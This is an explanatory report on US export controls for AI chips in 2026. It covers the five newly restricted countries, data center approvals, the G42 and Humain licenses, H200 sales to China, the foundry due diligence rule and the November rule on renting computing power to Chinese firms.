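Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) criticizes the rule for giving no country-by-country evidence. It also objects that BIS has not shown how much more effective licensing would be than better enforcement of existing controls. Singapore is a center for distributing technology, and Malaysia and Thailand have complex electronics industries, but neither fact shows that a country tolerates illegal diversion.

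Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company, is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. ABC News reports that it also sells computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia, including some in Malaysia. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive days before the rule came out, amid scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. Bureaucracy Times notes that BIS did not mention the company as a reason for the rule.

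CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) likewise presents the restrictions as an attempt to close a loophole that Chinese firms had used. In *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies*, Okun and Viterale (2026) write that companies in Singapore and Malaysia had tried to belong to both the American and Chinese technology ecosystems. That may help explain Washington's suspicion, though having Chinese customers is different from smuggling chips to China.

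None of this explains why BIS put Brazil on the list. BIS may have intelligence it cannot publish about Brazil or the other four countries. But without some account of the evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether BIS picked the five worst cases or just the five it knew about, and governments that want to stay off the list cannot tell what to fix. Critics can press BIS on this in public comments until 19 January 2027.

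Singapore's government replied that the country was a trusted business hub with a strong rule of law, and that it did not condone companies using their links to Singapore to get around other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). The government also said it was going through the details of the measure with US authorities.

Malaysian Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rule for American firms but rejected limits on investors from other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). The rule exempts American firms, so Malaysia has agreed to the exemption but objected to the license requirement itself.

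## Approved data centers, named buyers and export packages

When exports of American chips to a country require a license, the Commerce Department can approve individual companies there to receive them. It can give a company standing approval as a validated end user (VEU) or license a single sale. In November 2026, Commerce also named groups of companies whose AI products US diplomats will promote abroad, but those companies still need any export license the law requires.

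### How a data center gets approved

BIS started the VEU program in 2007 and opened it to data centers in October 2024. Approval covers the chips and other controlled items a data center needs, but not "600-series" items, which are mostly military goods, according to the law firm Nixon Peabody (2024).

A company in Abu Dhabi that wants to fill a data center with American chips can apply for VEU status itself, or a supplier can apply on its behalf, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* (2024). Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that BIS may ask for details of the company's customers, its compliance procedures and the safeguards that protect the technology. Customers matter because a data center can rent its chips to someone who could not legally buy them. The host country's government must also give the United States assurances about the technology's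 security.

Often one company owns the data center building, another owns the servers and a third runs the network. In January 2025, BIS said the owner of the computing equipment should apply for approval. An owner that could not vouch for everything had to name the other companies involved, and BIS could ask them for written assurances.

The guidelines BIS added that month covered physical security, cybersecurity, staff, compliance with export law and respect for human rights (CustomsMobile, *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*). Applicants could show either a track record or a credible plan, so new operators could also qualify.

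The End-User Review Committee decides which companies to approve. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), its members come from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments, with Commerce as chair, and they consider the level of the technology, the end customers and the compliance plan. An approved company must keep records, report to BIS and let US officials inspect its site.

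The committee can also remove a company or shorten the list of items it may receive. In 2025 BIS withdrew the VEU status of Samsung's and SK Hynix's chip factories in China, with 120 days' notice. Once a company loses the status, new shipments to it need a license, but it doesn't have to return equipment that has already arrived. The threat of removal therefore works best on a data center that still wants more chips.

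### Worldwide and single-country approval

The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 split the data center validated end user (VEU) program in two. Companies headquartered in the United States or a partner country could apply for universal VEU status, which let them build in most of the world with a single approval. National VEU status covered one host country at a time and was open to companies from anywhere except Macau and the embargoed countries.

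A company with Universal status had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI computing power in the United States and partner countries, and it could put no more than 7 percent in any one other country. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States.

For example, an American company with the equivalent of a million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could have put up to 250,000 in non-partner countries, but no more than 70,000 in any one of them, so it would have needed at least four such countries to use the full 250,000.

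A national VEU's own allowance in the host country rose to about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027. All the unapproved buyers in an ordinary middle-group country could have shared only about 49,900, less than a sixth as many.

Both variants were still in the regulations in August 2026. They were part of the Diffusion Rule, so the rule's repeal in November most likely returned the program to the single version of October 2024. That version is useful only in countries where chips still need a license, such as the Gulf states and the five that BIS added in November.

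Nixon Peabody noted that BIS had not publicly named any data center VEUs when the program opened, and no company is publicly known to have obtained the status since. One likely reason is that BIS never enforced the worldwide license requirement, so companies in most countries had nothing to gain from approval. The largest Gulf buyers got their chips without VEU status.

### Licenses for G42 and Humain

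The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia belong to country group D:4, so exporting AI chips there has required a license since 2023. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 of Abu Dhabi and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to buy advanced chips. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB300s.

These are large quantities. The B200, an earlier Blackwell chip, has a TPP of about 36,000, and the GB300 is faster. Even at the lower figure, each company's allowance exceeds what the Diffusion Rule would have given an ordinary middle-group country through 2027:

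35,000 × 36,000 = 1,260,000,000 TPP, against a country cap of 790,000,000 TPP

Commerce made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not publish the details, so outsiders cannot tell, for instance, which customers the companies may serve or what would lead BIS to stop shipments. The missing details matter especially for G42, because members of Congress had earlier questioned its ties to Chinese companies.

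A license for one buyer lets officials write conditions to fit that buyer's weaknesses, which a country rule cannot do. It also lets them tie the decision to other deals. Commerce announced $20 billion in commercial deals with Saudi Arabia on the same day as the two approvals, according to the International Trade Administration's *Press Releases*. The timing does not prove that one depended on the other, but that is hard to rule out because the license conditions are secret.

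### Nvidia's H200 and Chinese buyers

In December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to approved customers in China. The H200 has the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100 but more memory and higher memory bandwidth. The Bureau of Industry and Security followed in January 2026 with a rule offering case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X fall within these limits, but Blackwell chips such as the B200 exceed them.

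Sellers have to meet a long list of conditions to get this review:

- The exports must not delay any American customer's order or take up factory capacity needed for American buyers.
- The computing power sent to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to US customers in the same product since its launch.
- A US-headquartered laboratory with no stake in the deal must test samples from every shipment in the United States.
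- The buyer must not be a military or intelligence user, and must screen out such users if it rents out the chips.
- The seller must give BIS a list of intended remote customers from China, Russia and six other places.

BIS counts American sales since a product's launch, so a seller can still include sales from the years when the H200 was Nvidia's best chip.

Another condition bars buyers that rent out computing power, and their cloud customers, from passing model weights trained on the chips to users the license does not name, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop them from publishing those weights, as Chinese developers often do with their models. BIS would have trouble enforcing the condition because weights carry no reliable mark of the chips that produced them.

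The policy covers only exports from the United States, so chips made abroad must first enter the country, where the importer pays a 25 percent duty, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff explains in *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Routing the chips through the United States makes the laboratory test possible and brings in revenue.

David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, argued that selling such chips would discourage Chinese rivals like Huawei from working harder to catch up. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, called this a "fantasy", according to BusinessWorld's *Trump’s greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) argued that the imports would give China time to move to its own chips. Sacks's argument depends on Chinese companies being free to choose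 Nvidia, but Beijing has not let them decide for themselves.

The Commerce Department approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, out of 3.4 million requested, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reported that the approvals ran from December 2025 through May 2026 and included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD.

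All four companies are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, though some approved buyers were added only after getting their licenses. Being listed does not by itself make a company a military end user under the EAR, so the approvals did not necessarily break the January rule. The approvals show that two departments can judge the same buyer very differently, even though both take part in license reviews.

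Far fewer chips seem to have arrived. China required its own import licenses, and by August ByteDance and Tencent had each received 10,000 H200s, according to *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (Moon, 2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that companies had to keep most of their US-licensed chips outside the mainland. That requirement is hard to meet under the US rule, because BIS presumes denial for Chinese-owned companies in places like Malaysia. Hong Kong would satisfy both governments, because it is outside the mainland but the EAR treat it as part of China.

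Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200's generation to China in the quarter ending 25 October 2026. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, that is about 80,000 chips, or 9 percent of the number approved. Interim chief executive Colette Kress said on 17 November that the company had since stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She gave no reason and said Nvidia had no plans for further shipments.

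Dille (2026), in *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*, reported that by 30 November Jensen Huang was back as chief executive and due to testify before Congress, and that Nvidia had announced larger export control and national security programs. Nvidia has not announced that the shipments will resume.

### The American AI Exports Program

Besides licensing what companies may sell, the Commerce Department tries to influence what foreign customers buy through the American AI Exports Program. President Trump ordered it in Executive Order 14320 of July 2025, and Commerce first asked companies how the program should work, including how much foreign involvement to allow, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program* (2025).

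In April 2026 the department invited consortia of companies to propose "full-stack" packages, which had to cover hardware, data systems, AI models, security and applications. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) also set conditions on ownership and content.

An American company without a foreign parent must lead each consortium. Commerce presumes that the hardware is American enough if US content makes up at least 51 percent of its value. The owner of an AI model must normally be at least 51 percent American. A consortium can use a foreign open-weight model, such as a French one, if an American company deploys and supports it, but it cannot use a Chinese one. Companies from China and other "countries of concern" cannot be members, subcontractors or local partners.

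Commerce can make exceptions for foreign companies that supply most of the hardware or the AI model, but only in packages for their home countries. It calls such companies "National Champion Enterprises". A South Korean chip maker could supply most of the hardware in a package for South Korea but not in one for Brazil.

Designation puts a package on a list that US officials show to foreign buyers. The consortium may also get introductions to foreign governments, referrals for federal financing and priority in license reviews. Commerce guarantees none of these, and designation does not replace an export license. A consortium that wants to sell H100s to a Malaysian company must still apply for a license and may be refused, although BIS may review its application sooner.

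The program drew 78 applications, three times what officials had expected, according to *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (IANS, 2026). *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that Commerce named the first 33 consortia on 16 November 2026, including one from Salesforce that combines the company's cloud services, AI models and software agents. Applications for single deals, which need not cover all five layers, opened on 30 November.

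According to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump to name dozen AI firms as 'national champions'*, the Wall Street Journal reported a day before Commerce named the consortia that the administration planned to name more than two dozen AI "national champions", including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia Among More Than Two Dozen AI* (2026) linked the plan to the exports program. But three days after the consortia announcement, Stan described the champions as a list to come, so the plan and the program may be separate. The label is confusing because in the April notice a national champion is a foreign company.

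### Transparency, speed and favoritism

| Route | What the public can see | Speed | What approval gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center VEU | Criteria and the list of approved companies | One long review, then no wait for each shipment | Permission to receive listed items |
| Individual license | Review policy, but usually not the license or its conditions | A review for each application | Permission for particular exports |
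| AI Exports designation | Criteria and chosen consortia | A 60-day target once a proposal is complete | Promotion and possible priority, but no permission to export |

The VEU program is in principle the most open of the three, but buyers have apparently preferred licenses. An operator that needs one large delivery has little reason to go through a demanding review for the sake of later shipments. It may also prefer terms that its competitors cannot read.

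Secrecy is the main weakness of individual licenses. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said that Congress had received a confidential list of H200 applications, as Shepardson and Freifeld of Reuters reported. The press had named ByteDance and Tencent as buyers by August, but the House Foreign Affairs Committee did not release the official records until November. Companies have good reasons to keep prices and technical plans private, but the committee's release shows that the government can publish buyers' names and chip quantities without revealing much else.

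Secret decisions also make favoritism harder to detect. Gregory Meeks, the committee's top Democrat, accused Trump of turning export controls into a "bargaining chip" in talks with China. The administration can reply that the law allows controls for foreign policy as well as security reasons, and that foreign policy includes negotiation. That is a fair defense of bargaining in general, but it does not help anyone judge whether a particular concession was worth the risk.

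In the exports program, officials judge whether each package serves the "national interest", without a scoring formula. CyberScoop's *Commerce setting up new AI export regime* described this as giving them wide latitude. Commerce can respond that there is no fixed number of places, so one consortium's success does not exclude another, and that rejected applicants can revise their proposals and reapply.

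The menu may have unlimited places, but officials have limited time to review applications. IANS reported that officials had warned of staff shortages, and the department announced the 33 consortia about two months later than its own targets implied for proposals filed by the deadline. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that companies with sales already under way have 90 days to obtain the new licenses under the November chip rule. If BIS reviews applications from designated consortia first, other exporters will wait longer, even if their buyers are just as safe.

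Some members of Congress want advance notice of AI chip sales. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced a bill in December 2025 that would require Congress to be notified of such sales to adversaries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025). Roll Call (2026) reported that the committee advanced the bill 42 to 2 the next month, despite White House opposition. The requirement would cover H200 sales to China, but not licenses for buyers such as G42 and Humain in friendly countries.

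## Approved chip designers and packaging companies

The lists described so far control who may buy a finished AI chip. A restricted company can try to get around them by designing its own chip and hiring a foreign factory to make it. In January 2025, BIS tried to prevent this with the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, which makes manufacturers treat most advanced chips as controlled AI chips unless a company that BIS trusts vouches for them.

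### What a factory knows about its customers' chips

A foundry such as Taiwan's TSMC makes many copies of a customer's design on a disc of silicon called a wafer. Each copy is a "die". A packaging company then mounts one or more dies in a protective case and tests the result. If the customer chooses the packaging company, the foundry may never see the finished chip.

Huawei, which had been under a strict US export ban since 2020, got AI chips through Sophgo, a Chinese design company. The House Select Committee on China (2026) described the case in a letter to BIS from its chairman, John Moolenaar. Sophgo ordered roughly $500 million worth of wafers from TSMC as if they were for its own products, then diverted them to Huawei. In October 2024, researchers at TechInsights found that TSMC had made a key die inside Huawei's Ascend AI processors. Moolenaar wrote that Huawei had obtained millions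 of these dies and that TSMC faced a possible penalty of $1 billion.

In 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told foundries to be suspicious of any product that combined more than 50 billion transistors with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that AI chips rely on. In the January 2025 rule, BIS acknowledged that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the control limits. A customer could even order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have a packaging company build it into a more powerful product. Foundries had trouble checking customers' claims because contracts could forbid them to analyze a design file, and it is hard to judge a chip's performance from the file anyway.

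### Overcoming the presumption

BIS therefore based the rule on the production process and the number of transistors, both of which manufacturers can verify. Since 31 January 2025, foundries and packaging companies have had to presume that a logic chip, meaning one that computes rather than stores data, is a controlled AI chip if it is made with a "16/14 nanometer" or more advanced process. The same applies to any logic chip with non-planar transistors, which rise above the silicon surface. These criteria cover many ordinary phone and television chips.

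Manufacturers must also presume that the chip is for data centers. According to ArentFox Schiff, the EAR normally exempt chips with a TPP below 4,800 that aren't designed or marketed for data centers. A television chip would usually qualify, but the foundry can't rely on the exemption until it has overcome the presumption. Companies further down the supply chain, such as phone makers, don't have to presume anything.

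The rule gave manufacturers three ways to overcome the presumption:

- The designer has "approved" or "authorized" status and provides a datasheet or similar statement showing that the chip's TPP and performance density (TPP divided by die area) are below the control limits.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the embargoed countries, and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
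- A packaging company on BIS's approved list packages the chip and attests to the same thing.

For comparison, Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors. Although Nvidia is an approved designer, export controls still apply to the H100 because an accurate datasheet shows that it exceeds the limits.

### One chip from design to delivery

Suppose a Malaysian start-up without approved status designs a processor for security cameras in early 2026 (the company and its numbers are invented). TSMC makes the chip on a process that fits up to 100 million transistors per square millimeter, and the die covers 160 square millimeters.

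The start-up can tell TSMC that the chip is far too slow for serious AI work, but TSMC may not rely on its datasheet. Malaysia is not among the places whose designers can be authorized. TSMC instead estimates the transistor count, multiplying the highest density the process allows by the area of the die:

100 million × 160 = 16 billion transistors

If TSMC packages the chip in Taiwan, it attests to this count and can ship without a license. If the start-up hires ASE, a Taiwanese packaging company on the approved list, ASE has to attest. If the start-up hires a company that is not on the list, nobody can give a valid attestation, and TSMC needs a license to ship the same chip.

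The limit applies to the whole package. If the start-up puts two of these dies in one package, the total is 32 billion and the chip fails the test in 2026. It would pass in 2027, when the limit for packages without HBM rises to 35 billion. The limit then rises to 40 billion for exports "in 2029 or thereafter". Read literally, the text provides no higher limit for 2028, so the chip would fail again that year. BIS presumably meant the 35 billion limit to last through 2028.

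This method can overstate the count because a real design may not fill the whole die at maximum density. In close cases, the manufacturer may use the chip's layout file to get a better estimate. That could require the customer's permission, given the contracts BIS had described.

### Getting onto the lists

The rule named 33 approved designers and 24 approved packaging companies. Most of the designers are American, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Boeing, but the list also includes Germany's Infineon, Taiwan's MediaTek and Japan's Sony. The packaging list is more international, with six South Korean companies as well as KESM Industries of Malaysia and HT Micron of Brazil.

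BIS and other agencies chose the first companies themselves. For designers, they considered factors such as the company's compliance with export controls, headquarters location and history of buying advanced chips.

Other companies have to ask BIS to add them. An applicant describes its owners, the advanced chips it expects to handle and any business with governments or militaries, and agrees to let US officials inspect its sites. The End-User Review Committee, which also approves data centers, decides on each application, taking into account the export controls of the applicant's home country. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an embargoed country cannot get onto either list, because BIS believes such companies could be pressured to give foundries false information. Other applicants can reapply after a refusal, and their suppliers can still apply for licenses.

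BIS created authorized status for designers it had not yet vetted. A designer qualifies without applying if it meets three conditions. It must be headquartered in Taiwan or a country in group A:1 or A:5, which BIS describes as places that take part in international export control agreements or otherwise have reason to comply. It must have no location or ultimate parent in Macau or an embargoed country, and it must agree to give the foundry information for BIS.

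Every quarter, the foundry reports what it sold to each authorized designer and submits a form with 21 questions, such as whether the designer lacks a website, shares managers with a company on a US screening list or is paying more than the market price. If the foundry answers "yes" to a question and cannot resolve the concern, it has to investigate further before going ahead.

BIS meant authorized status to be temporary and originally planned that, from April 2026, only designers that had applied for approval would have it. It then postponed this limit to 31 December 2026, giving companies more time to apply and itself more time to process their applications. BIS estimated in *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) that the delay would bring 75 more requests and 20 more approved designers.

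After that date, a designer keeps authorized status for only 180 days after it submits its application. On this reading, which ArentFox Schiff shares, a German designer that applied in January 2026 and is still waiting for a decision will lose the status at the new year, while one that applies on 31 December will keep it until 29 June 2027. The summary of the April rule suggests a more generous reading, in which everyone who applies in time gets 180 days from the deadline. Under either reading, a designer will lose its status if BIS takes too long to decide.

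### What changed in November 2026

For much of 2025 and 2026, companies could not be sure that the presumption still mattered. It depended on a worldwide license requirement that first appeared in the Diffusion Rule, which BIS stopped enforcing in May 2025. Moolenaar wrote in August 2026 that, as far as the House Select Committee on China knew, TSMC and other foundries were still following the foundry rule. But he worried that they might stop, and asked BIS to confirm that the rule was still in effect. A committee press release, *Moolenaar* (2026), called BIS's list of vetted customers an "allied whitelist".

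The November rule kept the presumption and made it harder to overcome for designers in places where AI chips need a license. According to 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, the change covers any designer located in groups D:1, D:4 or D:5 or the five newly restricted countries, or with an ultimate parent there. These designers can now overcome the presumption only if they have approved or authorized status. A transistor count is no longer enough, even if it comes from TSMC or an approved packaging company.

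| Designer | What overcame the presumption before 19 November 2026 | What overcomes it now |
|---|---|---|
| MediaTek (approved) | Its own datasheet | Its own datasheet |
| German company without approval | Its own datasheet if authorized, or a transistor count | The same, but authorized status becomes temporary after 31 December |
| Malaysian company without approval | A transistor count | Nothing, unless BIS approves the company |
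| Chinese company | A transistor count | Nothing, and the company cannot be approved |

A valid transistor count must come from the foundry that packages the chip or from an approved packaging company.

The Malaysian start-up's camera chip still has 16 billion transistors, but TSMC now needs a license to send it to Malaysia. The start-up can avoid the license requirement only by getting BIS's approval, since none of the five countries is in group A:1 or A:5. An American-owned designer in Malaysia should face fewer obstacles, because chips for companies with a US parent are exempt from the requirement there.

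Chinese designers lose the most. Until November, TSMC could make them an advanced phone chip without a license if a trusted company reported a low enough transistor count. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) says TSMC reportedly stopped deliveries within days of the new rule, threatening supplies of chips for smartphones, televisions and cars.

The change could also hurt South Korean manufacturers. 이 reports that the designers who had relied on transistor counts were mainly small ones without approved status, and that the restrictions could affect Samsung's foundry business and the country's packaging companies.

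Moolenaar had also suggested that if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) repealed the Diffusion Rule, it could create a separate worldwide license requirement for foundries and packaging companies. BIS repealed the rule, but its summary of the November changes doesn't mention such a requirement. Without one, a foundry could send a powerful chip to an unapproved designer in Chile without a license, because the presumption only affects how the chip is classified, and AI chips bound for Chile no longer need a license. A Chinese front company could exploit this if the foundry failed to discover who owned the company.

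### Are the restrictions too broad?

Chip makers introduced 16 and 14 nanometer processes more than a decade ago, and many products that use them have little to do with AI. In January 2025, BIS considered it "very unlikely" that a chip below the transistor limit was an advanced AI chip. The November rule still requires foundries to get licenses for such chips if the designer is Chinese.

BIS says it made the change because the government needs "critical oversight" of companies from certain countries that use advanced factories elsewhere. A more specific concern is that Chinese investors could set up a front company in Southeast Asia and divide an AI chip into parts that each stay below the limit. This is possible in principle because the limit applies to each package, and a buyer can connect many packages. But the concern is much stronger for a chip with 29 billion transistors than for a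 television chip with 3 billion. BIS could have set a lower limit for these designers instead of ending the use of transistor counts.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade group, submitted comments and questions on specific foundry provisions in March 2025 (SIA 2025). The law firm Morrison Foerster expects some of the November changes, including ones that companies did not anticipate, to have major consequences for many industries.

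In the January rule itself, BIS had responded to concerns about paperwork. It said companies had asked for clearer guidance on checking chips, which fixed thresholds provided. It made foundries responsible for reporting because only a few can make such advanced chips, while there are many designers. BIS expected 375 more license applications a year from the rule, but argued that most designers could avoid licenses because the places eligible for authorized status accounted for the vast majority of foundry revenue.

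That last argument hardly applies to small designers, which contribute little to a foundry's revenue and are less likely to have approved status. It will also weaken after 31 December, when designers in those places will have to apply for approval to rely on authorized status.

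## Renting chips from abroad: the November 2026 rule on remote access

A Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia's best chips can rent them from a data center in another country. It sends its data and programs over the internet, trains a model on the rented chips and downloads the weights. Until November 2026, US export rules restricted the sale of these chips but generally did not restrict renting them. BIS now requires a license to supply AI chips to foreign data centers that rent out a lot of computing power to companies from Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

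### How the gap arose

BIS had long advised that the EAR did not cover renting out computing capacity over a network. So when BIS began restricting sales of AI chips to China in October 2022, Chinese companies could still rent access to them. iFlyTek, a Chinese AI company, used Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, by renting through third parties, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls cloud access "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot import the chips.

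In November 2023, BIS began to require licenses for advanced chips going to Chinese-owned companies in other countries, giving a Chinese cloud provider as an example. A Beijing company could therefore no longer fill its own data center in Thailand with these chips without a license. But a Thai company could buy the same chips and rent all of them to the Beijing company.

On 12 January 2026 the House passed a broader measure, the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department regulate foreigners' use of controlled items through the internet or cloud services, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, expected that cloud companies would need to check their foreign customers more closely and keep better records of each transaction. In November,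 BIS used its existing power over chips rather than relying on the bill.

### The guidance of May 2026

Before BIS addressed companies that rent chips, it had to settle whether its 2023 requirement for Chinese-owned companies that buy them still applied. That requirement had its own place in the regulations until January 2025, when the Diffusion Rule moved most of it into the section that contained the new worldwide license requirement. Four months later, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, which left most of the 2023 requirement in a provision that BIS had apparently suspended.

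BIS clarified the scope of the enforcement pause on 31 May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. The pause covered only what the Diffusion Rule had added, so it did not affect the older license requirement for Chinese-owned buyers. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* also describes that requirement as "fully in force" throughout the pause.

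BIS has the better legal argument, because its 2025 announcement concerned the Diffusion Rule's new requirements. But exporters had reason to be confused, and BIS took a year to clarify the matter. In the guidance, BIS also referred companies to the procedure for reporting their own violations, which suggests it expected some to discover sales they should not have made.

The guidance did nothing about rental. A Thai-owned data center with a Chinese tenant could still buy chips without a license.

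### Which data centers the rule covers

The November rule adds a license requirement for sellers that have "knowledge" that their chips will go to a data center that provides a "significant" volume of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an embargoed country. The data center can be in any foreign country, including a close ally. According to Morrison Foerster, the requirement also covers related software and technology and servers that contain the chips, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately.

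"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP, so a data center can supply up to 758 H100s or about 333 B200s without reaching the limit. This is small for frontier training. Running at 40 percent of their top speed, 758 H100s would need about 10.6 years to perform 10^26 operations, the Diffusion Rule's threshold for controlling a model's weights. In three months they would perform about 2 percent of those operations. A tenant just under the limit could still train a modest model, adapt an existing one or run one for many users.

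BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", so a company cannot avoid the limit by splitting a tenant's chips among them. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power they sell to Chinese companies from the rest.

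Whether to add several tenants' computing power together is less clear. Suppose two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s in the same building. Together they use 12,659,200 TPP, which is over the limit, but each uses only about half the limit. The law firm Morrison Foerster writes of a total supplied to "companies", which implies adding them together, while the Bureau of Industry and Security summarizes the control in terms of access for "an entity". The firm says companies should consider commenting on the threshold and how the total is calculated.

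### Who counts as a Chinese customer

A company meets the test if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so a Shanghai firm cannot avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. A start-up that Chinese citizens founded in Singapore does not meet the test if its real headquarters is there and it has no parent company.

The rule also covers indirect access. If a Singapore reseller rents 1,000 H100s from a data center and passes access on to a company in Shanghai, the data center is still supplying the Shanghai company.

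The Bureau of Industry and Security expects "robust due diligence" from chip exporters, foundries abroad and data centers. They have to find out whether people or companies in Macau or embargoed countries own any part of a customer or control it, even indirectly. These checks go further than the license test. A Chinese investor with a 20 percent stake in a data center's tenant is not ordinarily the tenant's parent, but the data center operator still has to find out about the stake and consider whether the investor actually controls the tenant.

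A seller cannot protect itself by not asking questions. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness from evidence that a company ignored or avoided the facts. A seller that receives an order for 5,000 chips from a new company with no visible customers should therefore ask who will use them.

The exemption for commercial recommender systems adds another thing to check. A company can use the same chips to run recommendations and to train a language model, and can switch between them without moving any equipment. A data center that rents out whole servers may not see which one its tenant is doing. The operator can ask for a written promise and look for suspicious patterns of use, but the exemption will depend heavily on what tenants say they are using the chips for.

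### A Malaysian data center with a Chinese tenant

Suppose a Malaysian-owned data center company wants to buy 2,000 H100s from an American distributor. It plans to rent 1,000 of them to the Singapore subsidiary of a Shanghai software company, which will use them to train a language model.

The distributor needs a license whoever the tenant is, because the rule added Malaysia to the countries where AI chips require one and the buyer has no American parent. The distributor then asks who will use the chips, traces the tenant's ownership to Shanghai and works out its share:

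1,000 × 15,824 = 15,824,000 TPP

This is above 12,000,000, so the sale needs a license because of its end use as well as its destination. BIS reviews both case by case and could refuse the sale, approve it, or approve it on condition that the tenant gets less.

If BIS refuses the license because of the tenant, the data center can find another customer or cut the tenant's share to 700 H100s (11,076,800 TPP). The sale would then need a license only because of its destination, though BIS could still take the Chinese tenant into account.

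| Data center and tenant | License because of destination? | License because of the tenant? |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian-owned, in Malaysia, renting 1,000 H100s to the Shanghai company's subsidiary | Yes | Yes |
| The same, but renting it 700 H100s | Yes | No |
| The same, renting it 1,000 H100s for a shopping site's recommendations | Yes | No |
| American-owned, in Malaysia, renting it 1,000 H100s | No, but the seller reports | Yes |
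| German-owned, in Germany, renting it 1,000 H100s | No | Yes |

An American-owned data center in Malaysia is exempt from the Malaysian license requirement but not from the requirement for Chinese tenants. An American cloud company that serves large Chinese customers from Malaysia therefore needs licenses for its chips, much as a local competitor does.

Suppose the company starts with the smaller rental and two years later raises the tenant's share from 700 H100s to 800, which is 12,659,200 TPP. It needs a license even though it isn't buying or moving any chips, and this time it has to apply itself because there is no seller. The EAR treat a change in an item's use or user within a foreign country as a "transfer", and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can require a license for a transfer as it can for a shipment. BIS holds whoever makes the transfer responsible, whether that is the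 data center's owner, its operator or someone else. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even to someone who had no part in the original sale.

### Why BIS licenses the chips and not the rental

Under the rule, some data centers need a license to receive or keep using American chips for certain customers, but renting out computing power does not itself become an export. The operator may see little difference in practice, but legally BIS is still regulating a physical item. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the rule narrows the agency's old position on cloud computing without completely overturning it.

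This approach let BIS act without a new law, and it uses the supply of chips, the main thing Washington controls. It also reaches foreign companies with no office in the United States. Morrison Foerster explains that a data center that incorporates American chips into its own equipment cannot rely on the usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of US content.

But the rule covers only exported chips. A chip that goes from a factory in Texas to a data center in Virginia has never left the country, so a Chinese company that rents it from Shanghai appears to be outside the rule. The Institute for Security and Technology describes the House bill as an attempt to extend export control law to some foreign use of computing power located in the United States. US officials can demand records directly from American data centers, which is a reason to treat them more leniently, but Chinese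 tenants would get the same computing power from them.

A Chinese company could also get around the rule by renting from several operators. For example, it could rent 700 H100s from each of five unrelated data centers and stay under the limit at every one. It would struggle to train one large model this way, because the chips have to exchange data constantly during training. It could much more easily divide the work of running a finished model for customers, since each data center can keep its own copy and handle different requests.

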